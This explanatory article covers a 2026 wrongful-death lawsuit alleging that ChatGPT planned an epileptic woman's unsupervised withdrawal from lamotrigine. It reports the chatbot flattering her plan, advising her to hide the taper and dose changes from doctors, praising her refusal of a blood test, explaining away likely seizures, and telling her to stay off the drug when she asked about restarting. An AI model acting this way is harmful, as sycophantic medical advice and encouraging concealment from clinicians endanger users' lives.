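# The Bowen Wan lawsuit: ChatGPT, epilepsy medication and a death in Seattle

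## The lawsuit in outline

On 27 October 2026 Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, a couple living in China, sued the artificial intelligence company OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their daughter, Bowen Wan. They filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state trial court. Bowen Wan was 31 and had severe epilepsy. She had moved from China to the United States and worked as a software engineer at Amazon. She died in February 2026 in Seattle, where she lived. Her parents allege that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, planned her withdrawal from lamotrigine, the drug she took daily to prevent seizures, and coached her to hide it from her doctors. They also allege that no doctor had recommended the withdrawal, as KIRO 7 reported in *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026). No court has ruled on the facts.

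The defendants are Altman and several OpenAI companies. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the parents bring eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death (which lets close relatives recover damages for a death caused by someone else's wrongful act). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* led with the allegation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a license. The parents want compensation, punitive damages and a court order changing how ChatGPT handles medical advice.

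### Timeline

Most of the dates come from the complaint, which opened the lawsuit and sets out the plaintiffs' allegations, and from an investigation by Teddy Rosenbluth that the New York Times published on the day of the filing. Outlets elsewhere picked up the investigation at once. The Straits Times in Singapore ran it as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), and the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) retold it at length in *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026).

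| Date | Event | Origin of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Wan's record of conversations with ChatGPT begins | Times review of the chat logs |
| November 2025 | Amazon tells her that it is cutting her job; to stay in the United States she needs a new one by mid-February | Times; the job loss also in the complaint |
| 16 January 2026 | Start of the plan to go from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none | Complaint |
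| About 10 February | End of the plan, which ran for about 25 days | Reckoned from the complaint |
| 11 February | Her last message to ChatGPT | Times review of the chat logs |
| 12 February | Estimated date of death | Complaint; Times, citing the medical examiner |
| 13 February | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, the model Wan used, from the ChatGPT app | OpenAI |
| 14 February | Friends find her body in her apartment | Times; the date also in the complaint |
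| 27 October | Her parents sue | Court filing |

She died an estimated 27 days after the plan began. The date is approximate because nobody was with her. Her parents asked friends to go in after failing to reach her for two days, according to a World Journal report that 凤凰网 carried as *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o in the middle of these events, but before anyone had found her body, so the removal was not a response to her death.

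### Terms

Epilepsy is a disorder in which the brain is prone to repeated seizures. A seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity that disrupts brain function, usually for a few seconds or minutes. In a tonic-clonic seizure, the form most people picture, the person loses consciousness while the whole body stiffens and jerks. Many seizures are less obvious. A person may stare, stop answering, or lose a stretch of time and come round without knowing that anything happened. Early in February 2026, Wan went silent for at least two minutes during a phone call with her father, which the Times treated as a suspected seizure. Much of the evidence about her last weeks comes from episodes like this one, which nobody saw, or from her own typed descriptions of how she felt.

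Lamotrigine makes epileptic seizures less likely only while a person keeps taking enough of it. Doctors therefore usually take patients off such a drug with a taper, a stepwise reduction of the dose. In Wan's case, the taper went down to zero. EconoTimes noted that on the drug's 2025 label, the US Food and Drug Administration warns that stopping abruptly may make seizures more frequent and calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks unless safety concerns require a faster withdrawal.

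Wan's taper lasted about 25 days, longer than that minimum. This may not help OpenAI, because the label is guidance for doctors who have already decided to withdraw the drug and does not establish that withdrawal is safe for a particular patient. Nicholas Poolos, Wan's neurologist, told the Times that with her history he would not have considered even a reduction. Her parents call the taper rapid, but the dispute is at least as much about whether she should have been coming off lamotrigine at all, and without a doctor's supervision.

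Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) is the death of a person with epilepsy for which no other cause is apparent. A pathologist reaches this finding by ruling out other causes, such as injury or drowning. People who take their medication as prescribed also die of SUDEP, so the finding alone doesn't show what triggered a particular death.

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that people converse with in ordinary language. Its replies come from a model, which is software that OpenAI has trained on very large amounts of text to continue a conversation plausibly and usefully. OpenAI changes the model from time to time but keeps the app's name, so someone who put Wan's questions to ChatGPT today would get answers from a different model and would learn little about what she was reading in January 2026.

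Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. On 29 April 2025 OpenAI announced that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. 凤凰网's *31岁华人女工程师之死，和ChatGPT的“致命”建议* (2026) cites this episode to help explain Wan's death. The connection is weaker than the article suggests, because her taper began more than eight months after OpenAI had gone back to an earlier version. Any flattery she received from GPT-4o in January 2026 did not come from the withdrawn update.

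### Where the facts come from

The complaint is one side's account, and lawyers choose what goes into such a document to help them win. According to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), Schenk Law Firm represents the family and has published its own material on the case. Much of the press coverage relays either the complaint or the firm's material.

Some of the complaint's claims are easier to check than others. The parents allege that before an appointment on 29 January, ChatGPT advised Wan not to tell her doctor about the taper. This can be checked against the chat logs. Medical experts will have to give opinions on whether the taper caused her death. The parents also allege that OpenAI put engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards. Wan's conversations can do little to prove a claim about decisions inside the company, so her parents would need internal documents or testimony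 from people who worked there.

Accounts of her epilepsy differ. 凤凰网's *31岁华人女工程师停药后死亡，家属指控ChatGPT指导减药并起诉OpenAI* (2026) reports the family's account that Wan relied on lamotrigine to control it. According to the Times, she was still having several seizures a month before the taper, a great improvement on earlier years, when she sometimes had several in a day. These descriptions are compatible, since "control" can mean fewer seizures as well as none. But the difference matters for causation, because a person who still has regular seizures runs some risk of SUDEP with or without a taper.

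The chat logs are the best evidence of what passed between Wan and ChatGPT. The Times obtained the whole record from February 2023 to February 2026, which contains more than 270,000 messages from both sides. The public has only the newspaper's excerpts and a few figures it calculated, and cannot yet see the messages surrounding a given excerpt. This is a particular concern when judging how often ChatGPT sent her back to a doctor. The Times did report that ChatGPT sometimes did so, which is some evidence that the newspaper chose its excerpts fairly.

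Wan wrote many of her messages in Chinese, the Times printed them in English, and the Chinese press then translated the English back. A phrase in a Chinese report may therefore have been translated twice, and may have lost fine points of tone that matter a good deal in an argument about encouragement.

Retellings also change what the figures count. The Times found that Wan voiced worry about the taper at least 158 times. One retelling on 凤凰网 turned this into 158 mentions of reducing the medication and, a few lines later, 158 conversations. Only the Times's count bears on whether ChatGPT had warning that she was frightened.

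Even full access to the logs would not show what Wan swallowed, because they record only what she typed and what ChatGPT answered. A blood sample taken after her death is better evidence of that. According to the complaint, the laboratory measured 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the bottom of the stated range of 3 to 14. This level fits a person who had largely or wholly stopped the drug, so it supports the claim that she followed the plan, at least roughly, but it doesn't show whose idea the plan was.

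The medical examiner of King County, which includes Seattle, gave the cause of death as SUDEP. Colliander attributes this finding to the family's law firm and EconoTimes takes it from the complaint, so both accounts come from the family's side of the lawsuit. There is no particular reason to doubt the finding, since a false statement about it would be easy to expose. But a medical examiner determines what a person died of and does not assign blame. The parents' case also depends on showing that ChatGPT led to the taper and that the taper led to the death, and the finding of SUDEP does not establish either.

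Rosenbluth also interviewed doctors. Poolos is the most important because he had treated Wan and knew her history. He spoke after her death, and one side or the other may well call him as a witness if the case goes to trial.

OpenAI has not yet offered a detailed defence against the parents' allegations. In a short statement to the Times, its spokesman Drew Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and pointed out that the version of ChatGPT Wan had used was no longer available. The statement does not commit the company to a position on the facts, but OpenAI will have to take one when it answers the complaint in court.

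### Where the case stands

The reports of late October 2026 cover the filing of the suit but mention no later steps, such as a formal answer from OpenAI, a hearing or a ruling. This is normal for such a new case. In California, a defendant ordinarily has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint and summons, and the two sides often agree on more time.

It is still undecided whether the case will proceed alone. Other plaintiffs had already sued OpenAI over GPT-4o in several California counties, and the state allows coordination, which puts similar suits from different counties before a single judge. On 3 February, nine days before Wan's estimated date of death, MLex reported in *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) that Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco court had granted a petition to coordinate 12 of these suits and paused them until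 a trial judge took over. The list of cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", includes suits from both Los Angeles and San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the court found that the suits share questions of law and fact and should all be heard in San Francisco.

Wan's parents have sued in the same city over the same model, so their case is an obvious candidate to join the coordinated cases, though none of the October reports lists it among them. If it joins, they would share with the other families the work of obtaining OpenAI's documents on how it built and tested GPT-4o. They might also wait longer for a trial, because the judge sets the pace for the whole group. The medical questions would still be specific to their case, because they depend on Wan's seizures, her dose and what lamotrigine was doing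 for her.

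## Bowen Wan's illness, layoff and use of ChatGPT

### Epilepsy and isolation

Bowen Wan, her parents' only child, worked on machine learning at Amazon. Colliander reports that doctors diagnosed her epilepsy when she was 14, and she lived with it for more than half her life. Medication kept it manageable for years. According to the complaint, as reported in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), her drugs became less effective around 2021 and she began to have seizures nearly every day.

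凤凰网 reported that other drugs did not control her seizures and that her doctors discussed whether she was a candidate for brain surgery. Neurologists usually raise surgery after two suitable drugs, taken properly, have failed to stop a person's seizures. This discussion suggests that her epilepsy was unusually hard to treat and that a drug that helped her would be hard to replace.

In 2021 she went on medical leave. She lived alone and mostly stayed home because she was afraid of having a seizure in public. This made it hard to make new friends, and frequent calls with her parents in China became her main contact with other people.

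By about a year before the layoff, Wan's doctors had been raising the dose of a newer drug, and her seizures had fallen to a few a month. Colliander credits lamotrigine with the improvement. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), citing KIRO 7, reports that she took lamotrigine for several years, which is longer than the improvement lasted. Both accounts can be true if she started on a low dose and improved only when her doctors raised it. Her prescription records would show whether this happened. If the higher dose did reduce her seizures, her own history was a warning of what might happen without it.

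### The layoff and the February deadline

On her 31st birthday, in November 2025, Wan learned that Amazon was cutting her job. She was still on medical leave and had until mid-February to find a new job so that she could stay in the country. According to 凤凰网, she was also waiting for Amazon's lawyers to provide material for her green card application.

Law360 identifies her as a Chinese national, but neither it nor 凤凰网 names her visa category. She most likely held an H-1B, the usual temporary visa for foreign software engineers. A work permit for recent graduates is unlikely, since it lasts at most three years for a science or engineering degree and she had been at Amazon since 2021 or earlier. She could also have held an L-1, which lets a company transfer its own staff from abroad, but that fits the reported deadline less well. Another employer can't take over an L-1, so finding a job would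 not by itself have solved her problem. Only her immigration papers could confirm which visa she held.

Federal rules allow H-1B workers who lose their jobs to stay for up to 60 days, or until their authorised stay runs out if that comes sooner. A new employer has to file a petition within that time. The worker may start the new job once the petition is filed, without waiting for approval. An offer on the last day would come too late, because before filing the employer must get a certification from the Department of Labor, which takes about a week. Wan therefore probably had to pass an interview by around the start of February.

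It's less clear where the mid-February date came from. The 60 days normally run from the last day for which the employer pays wages, so a mid-February deadline would mean that Wan's pay ended in mid-December, about a month after she got the news. But when Amazon announced some 14,000 corporate job cuts in late October 2025, it offered most of the affected staff 90 days to look for another position inside the company. If Wan had similar terms, 90 days from November would also end in February. In that case her employment ended in mid-February, the 60 days only began then, and she may have had until April. Her last payslip would show which explanation is right, but the date she believed in is the one that matters for understanding her state of mind.

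The green-card application offered little protection. In the usual employer-sponsored process, the company first shows that it could not find a suitable American worker, then petitions for the employee, and only then can the employee apply for residence. Applicants from China often wait years between the second and third steps. Someone who has reached the third step can generally stay while the government decides. Since Wan had a deadline, she had probably not reached that step. An employer that has eliminated a job also has little reason to keep sponsoring someone for it.

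Going home and trying again later would have been difficult too. A presidential proclamation of September 2025 required employers to pay $100,000 for most new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, but not for workers changing jobs within the United States. If she did hold an H-1B, she was much easier to hire before she left than afterwards.

### Why she blamed lamotrigine

WPXI reports that Wan was having trouble with her memory and speech and feared that this would make it hard to find a new job. 凤凰网 reports that she worried about technical assessments and about interviews in English. Software companies commonly ask candidates to solve a programming problem while explaining their reasoning aloud, so an applicant who loses words or answers slowly can fail even if she knows how to do the work. Wan would also have been interviewing in a second language after about four years away from her job.

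Her suspicion of the drug was reasonable. Lamotrigine's US label lists "speech disorder" among the side effects seen in trials where adults took the drug alongside their existing epilepsy treatment. About 3 per cent of those on lamotrigine reported it, compared with none on placebo. Dizziness and poor coordination were much more common, and either can make a person feel slow.

Still, lamotrigine tends to impair thinking less than many other epilepsy drugs. Meador, Loring, Vahle and colleagues (2005), in *Cognitive and Behavioral Effects of Lamotrigine and Topiramate in Healthy Volunteers*, gave both drugs to people without epilepsy and found that lamotrigine impaired their thinking far less than topiramate did. Lamotrigine could still have affected Wan, since a drug that is mild on average can have stronger effects on a particular patient, especially alongside other drugs. But other causes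 were also possible. Seizures can disturb memory and language for hours or days afterwards, and she was still having several a month. She also took an antidepressant, which she had earlier blamed for clouding her thinking.

She needed a doctor to sort this out. A neurologist could have measured the level of lamotrigine in her blood, checked whether her speech was worse soon after a dose, arranged formal tests of memory and language, and looked for seizures she had not noticed. Depending on the results, a doctor might have changed her antidepressant or the timing of her doses, or tried another epilepsy drug before reducing the lamotrigine. Poolos, her neurologist, told the Times that he would not have considered taking her off lamotrigine, but these other options would still have been open.

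There is some evidence that Poolos, Wan's doctor, would have listened to her. When she asked to change her antidepressant, in a request that ChatGPT had helped her draft, he agreed to an adjustment but thought the dose she proposed was too low to work. ChatGPT then told her that she could cut the pills herself without telling him.

### From insurance questions to 1,500 messages a week

Wan began using ChatGPT in 2023. Some of her early questions were about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. The chatbot could explain, in Chinese and at any hour, the many forms that someone on long medical leave in a foreign country has to deal with. Over time she discussed more of her life with it, including her medication, and told it that she saw it "as a friend". By 2025 she sometimes talked to it for hours, late into the night.

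The figure of 1,500 messages a week in 2025 comes from the Times's analysis of Wan's logs, but the retellings leave it unclear whether that includes ChatGPT's replies. Harrison Dupré writes that Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages "with ChatGPT" each week, while 凤凰网 writes that she sent that many.

The figure of 1,500 messages a week in 2025 almost certainly counts only the messages she sent. The record contains more than 270,000 messages from both sides over about 156 weeks. If the 1,500 included ChatGPT's replies, 2025 would account for about 78,000 messages, leaving 192,000 for the other 104 weeks, or roughly 1,850 a week. She would then have used ChatGPT less in 2025 than in the rest of the period, which contradicts reports that her use had grown by then. If she sent 1,500 a week herself and got about as many replies, 2025 would account for about 156,000 messages. The other weeks would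 then average about 1,100 messages, around 550 of them hers, which fits the reported growth.

She was therefore sending more than 210 messages a day, or about one every four and a half minutes over a 16-hour day. Many were presumably short, but even at half a minute each, writing them would have taken more than 12 hours a week, not counting the time spent reading replies.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) reported that in July 2025 about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Wan sent nearly 60 times as many. The average includes people who asked one question all week, so the ratio would be much smaller against other daily users, but her use was plainly far outside the ordinary. Her subjects were less common too, as the study classified only 1.9 per cent of messages as being about relationships and personal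 reflection.

A high message count doesn't by itself show that someone is attached to a chatbot, since a programmer can send hundreds of messages in a week while fixing code. But Wan also described her relationship with ChatGPT as a friendship, and according to 凤凰网, she called her parents less often as she came to treat it as a friend.

### Research on heavy use and loneliness

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of how ChatGPT affects its users emotionally. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a randomised trial. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal,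 non-personal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever group they were in. But participants chose how far to go beyond the five minutes, and someone who was having a lonely month may have talked to the chatbot more for that reason. The evidence is firmer on the type of conversation, which the researchers randomly assigned. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Since every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the participants would have been better off without one.

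The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), ran automated classifiers over more than three million real conversations to find signs of emotional engagement, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. This is again a correlation, but it shows why little can be inferred about somebody like Wan from averages over all users. Ten months before her taper, OpenAI had evidence that a small group of its users might be becoming dependent on the product.

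Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use. *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025), a larger successor to the MIT trial, is less encouraging. Its trials, with 3,532 people, varied how strongly a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They found signs of lasting attachment but no discernible benefit to psychological and social health. These results are compatible, because a conversation can make someone feel better that evening without improving their wellbeing over a month.

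None of these studies tested anything close to Wan's level of use. Participants in the four-week MIT trial exchanged a little over 300,000 messages in total, or fewer than 80 a week each, even if participants wrote all of them. Wan sent about 20 times as many a week, for far longer than four weeks. The trial also wasn't designed to study people with a serious illness who lived alone.

The order of events in her own life is more informative. She went on leave and withdrew from public places in 2021, about two years before she began using ChatGPT, so the chatbot did not start her isolation, though it may have deepened it. The drop in calls to her parents is some evidence that it did, but people also call home less when they are ill or have bad news they don't want to share. Comparing her phone records with the dates in the chat logs could at least show whether the calls fell off before or after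 her messages to ChatGPT increased.

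## What the chat logs show about the taper and the concealment

Wan's parents decided to sue after looking at the ChatGPT conversations on her phone while settling her affairs, according to 凤凰网. The conversations span three years, and the plan to stop lamotrigine appears in the last four weeks. In a 2025 exchange about a different drug, ChatGPT eventually approved of her taking less than her doctor prescribed and not telling him.

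### The antidepressant in 2025

Wan feared that her antidepressant would keep her from returning to software development. ChatGPT compared drugs and doses for her, then helped her write to Poolos. This was a sensible way to use a chatbot, because Poolos, a doctor, still made the decision and could refuse. He did object that the dose she proposed was too low.

When Wan showed ChatGPT the doctor's reply, it suggested that she let him prescribe what he thought right and then decide for herself how low to start. Harrison Dupré quotes it as saying she could "start microdosing". Wan then asked whether they could cut the pills "without telling the doctor", and ChatGPT answered, "yes, you can absolutely do that". In the published excerpts, ChatGPT proposed departing from the prescribed dose before Wan did, but she was the first to propose hiding it.

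ChatGPT called this a very common kind of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit, especially for "highly cognitively sensitive" patients like her. Several medical professionals told the Times that they had never heard of the term. That is less significant than it seems, because the conversation was in Chinese. ChatGPT may have used everyday words for adjusting one's own medicine, which is roughly how 凤凰网 puts it, rather than a technical term that doctors would recognise.

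The claim that doctors quietly allow the practice is more serious. Some patients do change their own doses with a doctor's approval. Many people with diabetes, for example, vary their insulin from meal to meal within limits agreed with their doctor. But if a patient secretly takes less than the prescribed amount and the drug seems not to work, the doctor may raise the dose or switch to another drug, wrongly believing that she has taken the full amount. ChatGPT's answer gave Wan a reason to think that her doctor would not mind, even though he had just told her that the dose was too low.

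### The plan to stop lamotrigine

In January 2026 Wan told ChatGPT that she wanted to take less lamotrigine so that she would speak better in job interviews. Both 凤凰网 and WPXI describe this as a request to reduce the dose, but the resulting plan went from 400 milligrams a day to zero. These accounts don't make clear whether Wan or ChatGPT first proposed stopping altogether, which is one of the most important things to check in the full logs.

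ChatGPT endorsed the idea and produced new timetables as she kept asking questions. It also predicted how her speech would improve as the dose fell. It had no good basis for this, since nobody had established that lamotrigine was causing her speech problems. The prediction made the plan a way to prepare for an interview and gave her a reason to keep going on days when she felt worse.

At first ChatGPT advised her to consult a doctor. Within hours, according to 凤凰网's account of the Times review, it was instead praising her for managing her medication herself. Nothing in the account suggests that she had learned anything new about her health in those hours. The most likely cause of the change is the conversation itself, since models can shift towards a user's view when the user keeps pressing it.

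ChatGPT lets people request a second answer to the same question or edit the question and try again, and the answers can differ. Wan may have done this whenever she got a caution, in which case she was partly selecting the advice she wanted. Only the full record could show whether she did, or whether the model dropped its cautions as she kept talking.

When Wan said she distrusted doctors, ChatGPT replied that their advice often comes from avoiding risk and may not fully consider what would be best for her. Doctors do sometimes order tests or refuse treatments mainly to protect themselves, but this was a poor description of her situation, because the main risk of stopping lamotrigine was that she would have a seizure.

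### The start date and the pace

The complaint gives 16 January as the first day of the plan. Press accounts based on the Times review say only that she asked in January, which is consistent with that. The date doesn't establish when she first raised the idea or when she actually took a smaller dose.

The accounts differ more on the pace of the taper. EconoTimes and KIRO 7 both say it took about 25 days, which would mean it ended around 10 February. WPXI also gives 25 days but adds that, according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT later sped up the reductions. If so, 25 days was the original plan, and Wan was off the drug before 10 February. His taper would then have been shorter than most of the press describes and closer to the two-week minimum on the drug's label.

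She may have wanted to taper faster because her deadline for finding a job was mid-February. A plan that ended on 10 February would have brought the promised benefits too late for most of the interviews that could still help her. This is a guess, but the logs could easily confirm it, because she would have had to mention interviews when the schedule changed.

The family's lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, gives a different reason for at least some of the changes. In a statement that Colliander quotes, he says that ChatGPT adjusted the schedule when Wan had seizures, but not whether it slowed the taper or sped it up. Slowing it would show that ChatGPT had recognised a danger and responded, although inadequately, while speeding it up would be much harder to defend. 凤凰网 links the new timetables to Wan's repeated questions, which could mean that she wanted a faster plan or that she was anxious and wanted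 to go over it again. Each changed schedule needs to be read with the messages just before it.

### The January appointment and the blood test

On 29 January, 13 days into the plan, Wan saw a doctor. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had advised her not to disclose the taper. The doctor wanted a blood test that would have shown her lamotrigine level. Wan declined the test, and ChatGPT praised her for it.

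According to 凤凰网's retelling of the Times review, ChatGPT approved of how Wan hid the plan from her primary care doctor, who was not her epilepsy specialist. It may have advised her to do so before the visit and then approved afterward. If she had already decided to say nothing, ChatGPT failed to talk her out of it, but if she was undecided, it may have taken away the best chance anyone had to stop the taper.

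The blood test might have exposed the plan. In most adults who take lamotrigine without interacting drugs, the body clears about half the drug from the blood in a little over a day, so the blood level adjusts to a new dose within about a week. Her level had probably fallen well below its usual value by 29 January. But the top of the laboratory range in the complaint is more than four times the bottom, so a level could halve and still be within it. The doctor might have needed her earlier results to notice anything wrong.

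Telling the doctor about the taper would have worked better than any test. If a primary care doctor had heard that a patient with severe epilepsy was coming off her main drug, the doctor would have had good reason to call her neurologist, and Poolos has since said that he would not have considered taking her off it. Wan may also have had symptoms to report by then. Colliander writes that she described confusion and gaps in time within a few days, apparently of starting the taper. If so, she may have been having more seizures than usual when she saw the doctor, who had no reason to suspect the cause.

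Wan and ChatGPT reportedly also discussed which dose to state at her immigration medical exam. Green card applicants see a government-approved doctor, who asks about their illnesses and medication. Epilepsy alone doesn't disqualify an applicant, but deliberately misstating an important fact can, so any advice to state a dose she wasn't taking would also have put her application at risk. The doctor would not have been treating her, but would have been another person who could ask why her dose had changed.

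According to the complaint, ChatGPT generally treated doctors as obstacles to manage. The exchanges about the antidepressant and the January appointment fit that description. The letter to Poolos is an exception, because ChatGPT helped her make a request to her doctor openly.

### Blank spells and trouble reading

During the taper, Wan told ChatGPT about several possible signs of seizures. In one episode, she was sitting on the sofa with her computer and then found herself lying in bed, with no idea what had happened in between. 凤凰网 notes that this resembled some of her past seizures.

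Wan could have moved from the sofa to the bed during a seizure. In some seizures that begin in one part of the brain, a person loses awareness but can still move, and may walk about or fumble with objects. Confusion afterwards can last for many minutes. She could also have gone to bed half asleep and forgotten it, which happens to healthy people. But given her history, and because she was coming off her medication, a seizure was the first thing to suspect.

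ChatGPT called the episode a "low-power mode" before sleep. The term comes from computing and has no medical meaning, but its familiarity may have made the explanation more convincing to Wan, a software engineer.

She also had trouble understanding what she read. ChatGPT attributed this to her brain moving from control by the drug to regulating itself. People who stop certain drugs do have temporary symptoms while the body readjusts, but trouble reading can also follow a seizure or come from many small ones. Nobody could have identified the cause from a typed description. A neurologist might have used an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp.

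凤凰网 mentions another strange feeling that may have been related to seizures, but doesn't describe it. ChatGPT told her that, now that she was off the drug, she was beginning to think about things like time, death and identity. Some seizures start with sudden dread, déjà vu or a feeling of being detached from oneself. A person could easily take these feelings for deep thoughts, and ChatGPT encouraged her to do so.

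The phone call early in February, when Wan went silent for at least two minutes, is better evidence than the others because her father was on the line. People often don't remember their own seizures, so she probably had more than she mentioned in her messages.

In ChatGPT's explanations, improvement in Wan's speech and thinking would mean that the taper was working, and decline meant that her brain was adjusting, so no symptom could count as a reason to stop. A doctor supervising a taper would normally decide in advance which signs should halt it, and for a patient with epilepsy the most important would be a suspected seizure.

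ChatGPT passes only a limited amount of recent text to the model, along with some stored notes about the user if that feature is on. Wan wrote so much that a description of an earlier seizure may no longer have been included when the model answered. This is only a partial excuse, because several of the explanations refer to coming off the drug. The model's input therefore evidently included the taper, which alone was enough reason to treat a blank spell as a possible seizure.

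### The 158 worries and ChatGPT's cautions

The Times counted at least 158 worries about the taper. If Wan expressed them all between 16 January and her last message on 11 February, she averaged about six a day. Some may have come earlier in January, while she was still deciding, which would make the average slightly lower.

At her 2025 average of 1,500 messages a week, she would have sent nearly 5,800 in those 27 days, and about one in 37 would have expressed such a worry. OpenAI could point out that this is a small share, but the share doesn't measure how serious the warnings were. A patient who reported a blank spell once in a month of small talk would still need a doctor. The repetition suggests that ChatGPT's reassurance kept wearing off and that she went back for more.

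On one of these occasions, Colliander reports, ChatGPT told her that she had absolutely no reason to worry. But WPXI reports that it occasionally told her to talk to doctors and to trust them. These cautions count in OpenAI's favour.

News reports agree less about how rare the cautions were. According to WPXI, ChatGPT left out such advice most of the time. 凤凰网 says, more narrowly, that it was missing from many conversations about dangerous symptoms. It would be more useful to know how many of ChatGPT's answers to the 158 worries told her to contact a doctor, and how many of those came after the blank spell. A caution was worth more on a day when she described a likely seizure than on the first day, before she had reduced any medication.

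The cautions also have to be weighed against ChatGPT's other advice. If the complaint is right about 29 January, ChatGPT told Wan to trust doctors but also to keep the taper from a doctor, although it was what the doctor most needed to know. She could follow both pieces of advice by going to her appointments and not mentioning the taper.

### The advice to stay at zero

After stopping lamotrigine, Wan asked ChatGPT whether she should restart it and taper more slowly. It told her to keep her dose at zero the next day and encouraged her to endure her discomfort. Harrison Dupré quotes it as telling her that even if "your speech is slow, your sleep is poor, you must persevere".

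The taper's only purpose was to make her speak more fluently. By this point ChatGPT acknowledged that her speech might be slow, but treated this as something to endure instead of a sign that the plan had failed. Poor sleep was also a warning sign, because lack of sleep is a common trigger of seizures.

Wan's own suggestion was closer to what she needed, though going straight back to 400 milligrams might not have been safe either. The label recommends restarting lamotrigine at a low dose if a patient has been off it for more than about five half-lives, usually several days. (A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug.) A high starting dose increases the risk of a severe and occasionally fatal rash. Anyone advising her needed to know exactly when she had last taken the drug and what else she was taking. The safe advice was to call her neurologist or an on-call doctor that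 day.

This exchange may be the most damaging one for OpenAI. In much of the earlier record, ChatGPT could be described as going along with what Wan wanted. This time she was looking for a way back, and going along with her would have meant helping her reach a doctor.

### The last evening

Wan sent her last message on 11 February, after 11 p.m. according to 凤凰网. Colliander gives only the date. She asked about pain in her head, and ChatGPT answered that it was not dangerous.

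ChatGPT had no way to confirm that. Headaches are common after seizures, and a person who loses consciousness alone may also fall and hit her head. The medical examiner's later finding of SUDEP implies that no such injury killed her, but nobody could have ruled one out that night from a text message. Most headaches are harmless, but she had just stopped her epilepsy drug and was reporting gaps in her memory, so the sensible reply was to tell her to get medical help that night and not to stay alone.

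The message also helps to date Wan's death. She wrote to ChatGPT so often that even one day of silence would have been unusual, so the lack of messages after the night of 11 February fits the estimate that she died on the 12th. The exact hour of the message is worth checking, however, because ChatGPT's exported records store times in UTC, which is eight hours ahead of Seattle in winter. A conversion mistake could move the message from late evening to mid-afternoon and lengthen the period in which she may have died.

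Better advice about the headache might not have saved her, because she could have ignored it or had a fatal seizure before help came. There had been better chances to help her earlier, when she asked about resuming the drug and at the appointment on 29 January.

### Whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT

The excerpts can't show what Wan would have done if ChatGPT had refused to help. She had a strong motive of her own and little time. She had also altered her medication before, and many people with epilepsy skip or reduce doses without asking anyone. She might have cut down on lamotrigine by herself, perhaps more abruptly than the plan called for.

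Her history is weaker support for this than it first appears, because ChatGPT was already involved in the antidepressant episode. It suggested starting at a lower dose and assured her that doctors tolerated this. Changes she made before she began using ChatGPT in 2023, or without mentioning them to it, would be better evidence of how she behaved on her own. Pharmacy records could help, since a patient who takes less than the prescribed amount tends to refill prescriptions late.

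Wan may well have started the taper without ChatGPT, because she herself wanted to reduce the drug. It's harder to believe that she would have continued it in the same way through blank spells and trouble reading if nobody had been explaining them away. She was frightened enough to raise her worries at least 158 times, and near the end she asked about going back on the drug. She might have stopped the taper after one firm answer.

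The full logs contain a rough test of whether ChatGPT's answers influenced her. ChatGPT sometimes told her to see a doctor, and her next messages should show how she reacted. If she dismissed the advice each time, she was probably determined to stop her medication whatever it told her. If she hesitated, put off the next reduction or began drafting a message to Poolos, and went on only after further reassurance, ChatGPT's answers probably did influence her.

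## Lamotrigine withdrawal, seizures and sudden death in epilepsy

Even if ChatGPT persuaded Wan to stop taking lamotrigine, her parents have to show that stopping it killed her. Nobody saw her die, so the medical evidence is indirect. It covers how the drug works, how much was left in her blood, what happens to other people who stop such drugs, and which people with epilepsy die suddenly.

### How lamotrigine prevents seizures

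Nerve cells signal to each other with brief electrical pulses. To fire a pulse, a cell opens channels in its membrane that let in positively charged sodium. Each channel then becomes inactive and cannot reopen for a moment. Lamotrigine binds to inactive channels and keeps them inactive for longer. This has little effect on a cell that fires occasionally, because most of its channels have had time to recover. But during a seizure, cells fire in long, rapid bursts, so many of their channels are inactive at any moment. The drug binds to more of them, and the burst dies away.

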